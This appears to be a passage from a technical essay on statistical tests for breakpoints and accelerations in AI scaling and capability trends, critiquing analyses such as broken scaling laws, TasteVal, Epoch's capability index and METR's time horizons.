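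A model-selection criterion such as AIC can rank only the curves being compared. On three-digit addition, the kinked curve beats the quadratic by about 22 AIC points, but this lead no longer looks like decisive evidence of a breakpoint when the guessing curve is added to the comparison.

### A curve that can bend at any sharpness

The choice between a smooth curve and a broken one is not all or nothing. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a formula from astrophysics that covers both. With one break, it is

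y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is an error or a loss, x is the scale, and a is the value that y approaches as x grows. If a is zero, the curve on logarithmic axes starts as a straight line of slope −c₀ and ends as one of slope −(c₀ + c₁). The break is at x = d, and f sets how sharp it is. As f approaches zero, the bend becomes a kink. Each further break adds another bracketed factor to the formula, with its own c, d and f. An abrupt jump needs two breaks, one where the curve turns steep and one where it levels off.

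The slope completes the middle 80 percent of its change, from 10 to 90 percent, while x grows by a factor of 81^f.

| f | Growth in scale during the bend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold |
| 0.5 | 9-fold |
| 0.25 | 3-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.6-fold |
| 0.01 | 1.04-fold |

The logistic curve is a special case, with a and c₀ equal to zero and f equal to 1/c₁. If f is well below 1/c₁, the error leaves its starting level more abruptly than it would on a logistic curve. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size and training data. They observed that curves always seem to enter or leave a flat stretch in the gentler way, with f tied to the change in slope. If this holds generally, models that rise above chance do so along a smooth bend.

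The 2022 paper calls any curve with at least one break "emergent", however gentle the bend, so nearly every curve in the paper counts. A fitted break in this sense is not evidence of a breakpoint. Testing for such a break is also harder than testing for a kink, because both d and f drop out of the formula if c₁ is zero. The Davies problem then involves two parameters, and a simulation has to refit both each time. The one-break formula has six constants, so fitting it to a family of eight models leaves only two degrees of freedom.

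### Predicting larger models

Held-out prediction avoids some of these problems. The researcher fits each curve to the smaller models' scores, uses it to predict the larger models' scores, and prefers the curve with the smallest prediction error. Extra parameters don't automatically give a curve an advantage, because a curve that fits noise usually predicts badly.

Caballero and Gupta's team compared their formula with four simpler ones in this way, mostly on curves of performance against the amount of training data. Their formula predicted best on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. This shows that real curves often bend, but a formula can forecast well without a sharp bend. The team also fitted the formula to scores from seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted the score of the eighth, but presented only tasks where seven sizes were enough. They report that scores on many other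 tasks vary so much between training runs that a forecast would need considerably more sizes.

Most such comparisons hold out very few model sizes. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) fits power laws to the errors of image-generating models with 7.6 to 130 million parameters, and predicts the errors of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2 percent on one set of tasks and 8 percent on another. This is good evidence against a large break between 130 and 458 million parameters, but it rests on a single larger size. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, tests the broken scaling law and its alternatives on 33 held-out checkpoints from only two model sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

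A curve of the wrong shape can also predict well. If a researcher fits a kink to the eight models in the steep smooth rise, the fit forecasts 70 percent for the next model and 91 percent for the one after, close to the true values of 75 and 90 percent. The error becomes clear only at the third forecast, 112 percent, which is an impossible score. A shape that predicts well on one task may also fail on another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that benchmark scores follow no predictable scaling law in most cases, and that a change of setup can remove one that seemed to hold.

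The most basic limit is that data from below a sharp break contain almost no sign of it. Caballero and Gupta's team showed this with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each setting. The break came at about 415 examples. Their formula forecast the rest of the curve accurately only when the data included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at the break.

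To test whether noise caused the failure, they generated noise-free points from the fitted formula. The forecast still failed unless the data reached at least 415 examples, so even averaging over infinitely many runs would not have helped much.

This follows from the formula, in which the bend multiplies the error below the break by (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f). With c₁ = 1 and a gentle bend of f = 0.5, the error at half the break's scale is 11 percent lower than the first line predicts. With f = 0.05, it is lower by about 5 parts in 100 million. No benchmark could measure a difference that small, and curve-fitting software would struggle to use it.

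A developer can therefore forecast a gentle bend from smaller models, but will usually learn of a sharp one only after training a model near or past it. A good record of forecasts doesn't rule out a sharp break at a larger scale, and the models below the break may be useless for forecasting the curve beyond it. The experiment varied training data for one tiny model, so the exact distances may not apply to model size, but the argument from the formula does. Finer measurements could still help when a curve looks sharp only because of how it is scored, since the small models then do contain a signal.

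### How wide could the transition be?

The gaps between model sizes limit what researchers can tell about the shape of a rise in scores. If a model scores 5 percent and another twice its size scores 48 percent, the score may have jumped at some size in between or risen smoothly over the interval. Both curves pass through the same points, so no test can tell them apart. Researchers can still report how wide the transition could be.

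One useful definition of width is the ratio between the size at which the score reaches 90 percent and the size at which it reaches 10 percent. By this measure, the steep smooth rise is 16-fold wide. Assuming that the underlying score never falls as models grow, the tested sizes put limits on the width:

- **Upper limit:** divide the smallest size that is clearly above 90 percent by the largest size that is clearly below 10 percent.
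- **Lower limit:** divide the largest size that is clearly below 90 percent by the smallest size that is clearly above 10 percent.

A model is "clearly" below or above a threshold if its whole confidence interval lies on that side. On two-digit addition, the GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters is clearly below 10 percent and the one with 175 billion is clearly above 90, so the upper limit is a 135-fold increase in model size. The models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 11.9 and 55.5 percent, so the lower limit is 1.9-fold. If the sampling of test items is the only source of noise, these results rule out an instant jump from below 10 to above 90 percent, but they are consistent with a rise spread over anywhere from a 1.9-fold to a 135-fold increase in size.

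Adding test items can sometimes tighten the upper limit with little extra work. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 8.9 percent on 2,000 problems, and its interval just reaches 10 percent. If it scored the same on 2,600 problems, it would count as clearly below 10 percent, and the upper limit would fall to 65-fold.

For most transitions, lowering the limit requires training models of intermediate size. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 never reached 90 percent, so the upper mark would have to be lower, such as 75 percent. The transition from 10 to 75 percent then lies between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a factor of 13.5. The table shows how far extra models could reduce this limit if each one fell clearly on one side of the rise.

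| Extra models | Trained all at once, evenly spaced | Trained one at a time, each in the middle of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 2.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |

The first extra model would have about 48 billion parameters. A score of 40 percent would not lower the upper limit, but it would show that the rise is not an instant jump between the two marks. If every new model scored either below the lower mark or above the upper one, the limit would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

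Assuming a particular shape can limit the width of a rise more tightly than the spacing between model sizes alone. In the invented jump from the first section, the score rises from 5 to 48 percent between 1.6 and 3.2 billion parameters. If the rise is really a logistic curve centred in that gap, a twofold width, measured from 10 to 90 percent of the rise, would move both neighbouring scores by about 4 points compared with a true jump. That is easy to detect if the noise is 1 point. A 1.4-fold width would move them by only half a point. The researcher could therefore rule out a twofold width but not a 1.4-fold one, as long as the logistic shape is right.

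All these limits assume that another training run at the same size would give a similar score. If scores fall into two clusters, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, repeatedly training one model in the middle of the gap between sizes could suggest a jump that isn't there. Each new run would land in one cluster or the other, so the gap would keep narrowing even if the chance of landing in the higher cluster rose gradually over a wide range of sizes.

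The researcher therefore needs several runs at both ends of the gap and must define width by the chance that a run succeeds. Five successes in five runs show, with 95 percent confidence, only that this chance is above 55 percent. To show that it is above 90 percent, all of 29 runs must succeed, and to show that it is below 10 percent at the smaller size, all of 29 runs must fail.

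## Breakpoint tests run on trends in AI capability

No published study seems to have used Davies's test on a curve of benchmark performance against model size. Researchers have instead looked for breakpoints in the progress of the whole field, nearly always with a model's release date on the horizontal axis. The closest study to the methods described so far is a sup-F scan from October 2026.

The Davies problem is the same on either axis, since a break date has no meaning if the trend never changes. But a model from 2026 differs from one from 2023 in its size, training data, training methods and how much computation it does before answering. A break in a curve plotted against date can therefore show that progress sped up, but not which of these changes was responsible or that an ability appears at a certain size.

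The noise also differs, because many of these studies keep only models that set a new record when they came out. A lucky high score then excludes later models that score slightly lower, so the errors are not independent. Researchers also can't add new releases to a past year, whereas a developer can always train another intermediate size. But new models keep coming out, so a claimed break can soon be tested on new data.

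### A scan of experimental taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how good AI models are at deciding which machine-learning experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The model under test only describes experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor used to train AI. Twenty models made six attempts at each of eight tasks, and at least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits.

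The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much processor time the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. Since their final scores rarely match, the comparison uses the lower one. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, and the expert took 40, the multiplier is 2. If a model takes 40 hours to reach its own final score, and the expert passed that score after 4, the multiplier is 0.1. A second measure, the performance multiplier, is the model's final score, regardless of time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

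Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each multiplier for the 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They ran a sup-F scan over every release date that left at least three models on each side. To get the p-value, they repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series made by resampling the residuals from the single line. They also scanned the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

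| Measure | Horizontal axis | Largest F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Release date | 26.5 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier | ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier | Release date | 7.2 | 0.12 |

All three scans peak at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later doubling time. The number of ECI points needed for a doubling fell from 15.7 to 4.6, so experimental taste began to improve faster relative to general capability.

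The last row has an F of 7.2. In simulations of a straight line plus noise with 17 models, F is at least that large about one time in eight, so the result is not significant at the 5 percent level. The simulation matters here because 7.2 exceeds the 5 percent threshold of about 5.9 in Andrews's large-sample table.

The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. It fell at GPT-5.2 in 48 percent of the resamples and at GPT-5.4 in 20 percent, with most of the rest at other nearby releases. Every resample used the same models, so these percentages don't reflect uncertainty from which models happened to exist.

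The break also remained under several changes to the analysis. The oldest models are far below the experts, so the main analysis compares them with GPT-4 and converts the result. Comparing every model directly with the experts did not remove the break. At least 91 percent of draws had an F above the 5 percent threshold in every variation except dropping the two newest models, which reduced the share to 82 percent. When the two lines had to meet, making the break a kink, the doubling time after the break was 2.5 months.

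### Why the two measures disagree

Both multipliers come from the same runs, but only one has a significant break, probably because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. Suppose an expert gets half of the final score after 2 hours, three quarters after 8 and all of it after 40. A model that ends at 0.5 on the performance scale has a compute multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05. One that ends at 0.75 has a multiplier of 0.2, and one that ends at 1 has a multiplier of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 raises performance by 50 percent and the compute multiplier fourfold, while going from 0.75 to 1 raises performance by only 33 percent but the compute multiplier fivefold.

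The measured values show the same pattern.

| Model | Performance multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

Each doubling of performance corresponded to a roughly fourfold rise in the compute multiplier between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a roughly twentyfold rise between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. Much of the break in the compute multiplier could therefore appear even if final scores grew at a steady rate.

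The compute multiplier is still a valid measure. A laboratory short of processors cares how much time a better researcher would save, and for that purpose the acceleration is real, but it is an acceleration in only one measure of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn overstate the opposite case when they write that final scores show "no acceleration". A p-value of 0.12 from 17 models is quite compatible with a moderate acceleration.

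### Whether smooth growth would explain the scan

The TasteVal scan compares a two-line fit with a single-line fit. It rejects constant exponential growth, but Jaffe and Sherburn report no comparison with a smooth curve. They describe the residuals from the single line as positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that would also appear if the trend were an upward-curving parabola.

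An F of 26.5 could also come from growth that sped up gradually. With 17 models, it implies that the split removed about 80 percent of the squared error. On evenly spaced points from a parabola without noise, a split would remove 94 percent, so a parabola with some noise could give the same result. Only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and those six are spread over two and a half years, so the data provide little evidence about whether growth changed abruptly or had been speeding up all along.

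After a kink, the doubling time stays at about three months, while on a parabola it keeps shrinking. Jaffe and Sherburn put the later rate, measured per ECI point, into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate AI research. The probability that improving taste alone would make progress accelerate without further help rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes the new rate will continue and carry over to much larger experiments.

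### The April 2024 kink

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind ECI. Individual benchmarks are too easy or too hard for most models, so they estimated a single capability number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

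A broken line fitted to the capabilities of frontier models has a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. The test required a ratio of at least 2 to detect an acceleration, so this result fell just short. Including sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

The rule is based on the ratio of two slopes and does not account for how precisely the data determine them, so it is not a significance test. When Ho and colleagues applied it to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the period covered. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

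Epoch AI repeated the analysis on ECI itself, with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The broken line beat the straight line on AIC and BIC, and on AIC in 90 percent of resampled data sets. That percentage measures how stable the comparison is, not how often a straight trend would produce the same result. Epoch reported no p-value and did not try a smooth curve.

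In the published scores, the kink at the chosen date has a t statistic of 3.2, which would give a p-value of 0.007 if the date had been fixed in advance. The Davies bound on the p-value, which accounts for the search for a date, is about 0.04. The kink is narrowly significant against a straight line if the noise is independent and of equal size. A series of records doesn't satisfy that assumption, and Epoch warns that some of the early scores are very uncertain.

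A parabola fits the same 17 scores better than a straight line but worse than the kink.

| Curve | Constants | Sum of squared errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Kink | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

A kink fits only slightly better than a parabola, but adding a kink to the parabola improves the fit a great deal. The t statistic of 5.0 would normally be good evidence for a break, but the combined curve falls just before April 2024, which a series of records can't do. It falls because progress in the data stalled. The record rose by nearly 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, but by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Neither a single kink nor a parabola describes this pattern, and part of the acceleration is a recovery from the stall.

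Epoch connects the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The dates don't quite match, since Epoch's 90 percent interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of these models, in September 2024. A sudden improvement in September could still explain the earlier date, because the fitted lines have to meet and the steeper one must start before the jump to reach the higher level.

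### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump and added the missing smooth curves. It compared eight descriptions of progress:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line with at most one breakpoint, chosen by BIC
- five smooth curves that can accelerate: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

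Epoch compared them by held-out prediction, moving the cut-off date forward step by step. It had decided in advance to judge them mainly by their error over the next six months. The four measures were ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (explained below), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

On the first three, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. The pair of separate lines fit best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. On each individual measure, though, several smooth curves did about as well. The evidence for faster progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for a breakpoint.

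To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch removed one observation at a time, or a block of daily values, and checked whether the ranking changed. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test, so it gives no false positive rate. The division into reasoning and other models has the same weakness as Hansen's example of the 1974 oil shock, because researchers came to see reasoning models as a turning point partly because scores rose after their release.

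WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasised in training. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results, so a speed-up on these measures might not extend to other work.

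### The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. In its original 2025 study, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

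Epoch AI's first analysis also placed a kink in METR's trend, in October 2024, with growth about 40 percent faster afterwards. Based on the horizons Epoch lists, this kink has a t statistic of about 3.2 and a Davies bound of roughly 0.03, similar to the ECI result. The slope before the kink depends heavily on two models from 2019 and 2020, nearly three years before the next record. Epoch lists the older one, a version of GPT-2, with a horizon of 0.04 minutes and an interval from almost zero to 0.13.

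The horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models because few of the tasks are hard enough for them. The errors are correlated between models, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty in the original calculation also tended to lower the 50 percent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which would make the trend look steeper.

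Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends to METR's data: constant exponential growth, two curves that can grow faster than exponentially (one of them quadratic), and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Constant exponential growth reached a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, the quadratic curve reached it in late 2029, and the levelling curve almost never reached it. These fits used data starting roughly where the 2024 kink would be. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that Moss says is hard to fit with a single smooth trend. Moss did not fit a broken line, the hypothesis most relevant to a breakpoint, because the programs took too long to run.

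In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that growth might be about to slow. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. On the raw scale, a 10 percent error on a 160-minute horizon counts about 1,000 times as much as a 10 percent error on a 5-minute one, so the results for the latest few models determine which curve fits better. Ge and colleagues also checked the fit only on the data used to make it, and described the result as an alternative hypothesis rather than a forecast.

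The plateau did not occur. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. A steepest point around June 2025 implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, because METR's estimates for record-setting models from around then are 91 and 110 minutes. METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, though the interval runs from 109 to 1,225. METR added models until May 2026, and the complete plot shows exponential growth.

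*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model was better than METR's at predicting outcomes on tasks that were not used to fit it.

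They accept the exponential trend and do not test for a break in it. Their method changes the horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases beyond METR's 95 percent interval. These include GPT-4 and other models from just before the supposed speed-up, so the slope leading up to the break is less certain than it appears in METR's plot.

### Capability has no natural scale

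Nguyen and Fithian's objection applies more widely. Saying that progress sped up assumes that the units on the vertical axis are equal, so that going from 120 to 130 ECI points is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Seconds and metres have this property. Benchmark results mainly show which of two models is better, and measuring how much better requires further assumptions.

Stretching every interval on the ECI scale below 129 points, where the fitted trend kinks, by a factor of 1.85 would remove the 2024 acceleration without changing any model's rank. The spacing on the scale comes from the logistic function that Ho and colleagues apply to every benchmark, adjusting only its position and steepness. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which fitted the benchmark scores about equally well, so the data don't require the logistic shape.

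The choice of tests can also distort the scale. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than METR's method allows for, steady improvement will appear to speed up once models reach them. ECI could have the same problem, because newer benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. Both measures would then show a speed-up at about the same time for the same artificial reason, so their agreement would add little evidence that progress had accelerated. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that reasoning models improved only at certain kinds of work.

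Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into task length. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's original horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). A speed-up in METR's trend would therefore also appear in this measure of ability, even if it doesn't correspond to an equal speed-up in the length of tasks.

A true kink is also harder to remove by rescaling than a gradual acceleration. Any smooth rescaling bends the lines on both sides of the kink but leaves the corner in place and preserves the ratio of the slopes right next to it, so a sharp enough break would appear on every reasonable scale. To see one, researchers would need many models released shortly before and after the break, but the ECI record has none from the eleven months before Claude 3 Opus.
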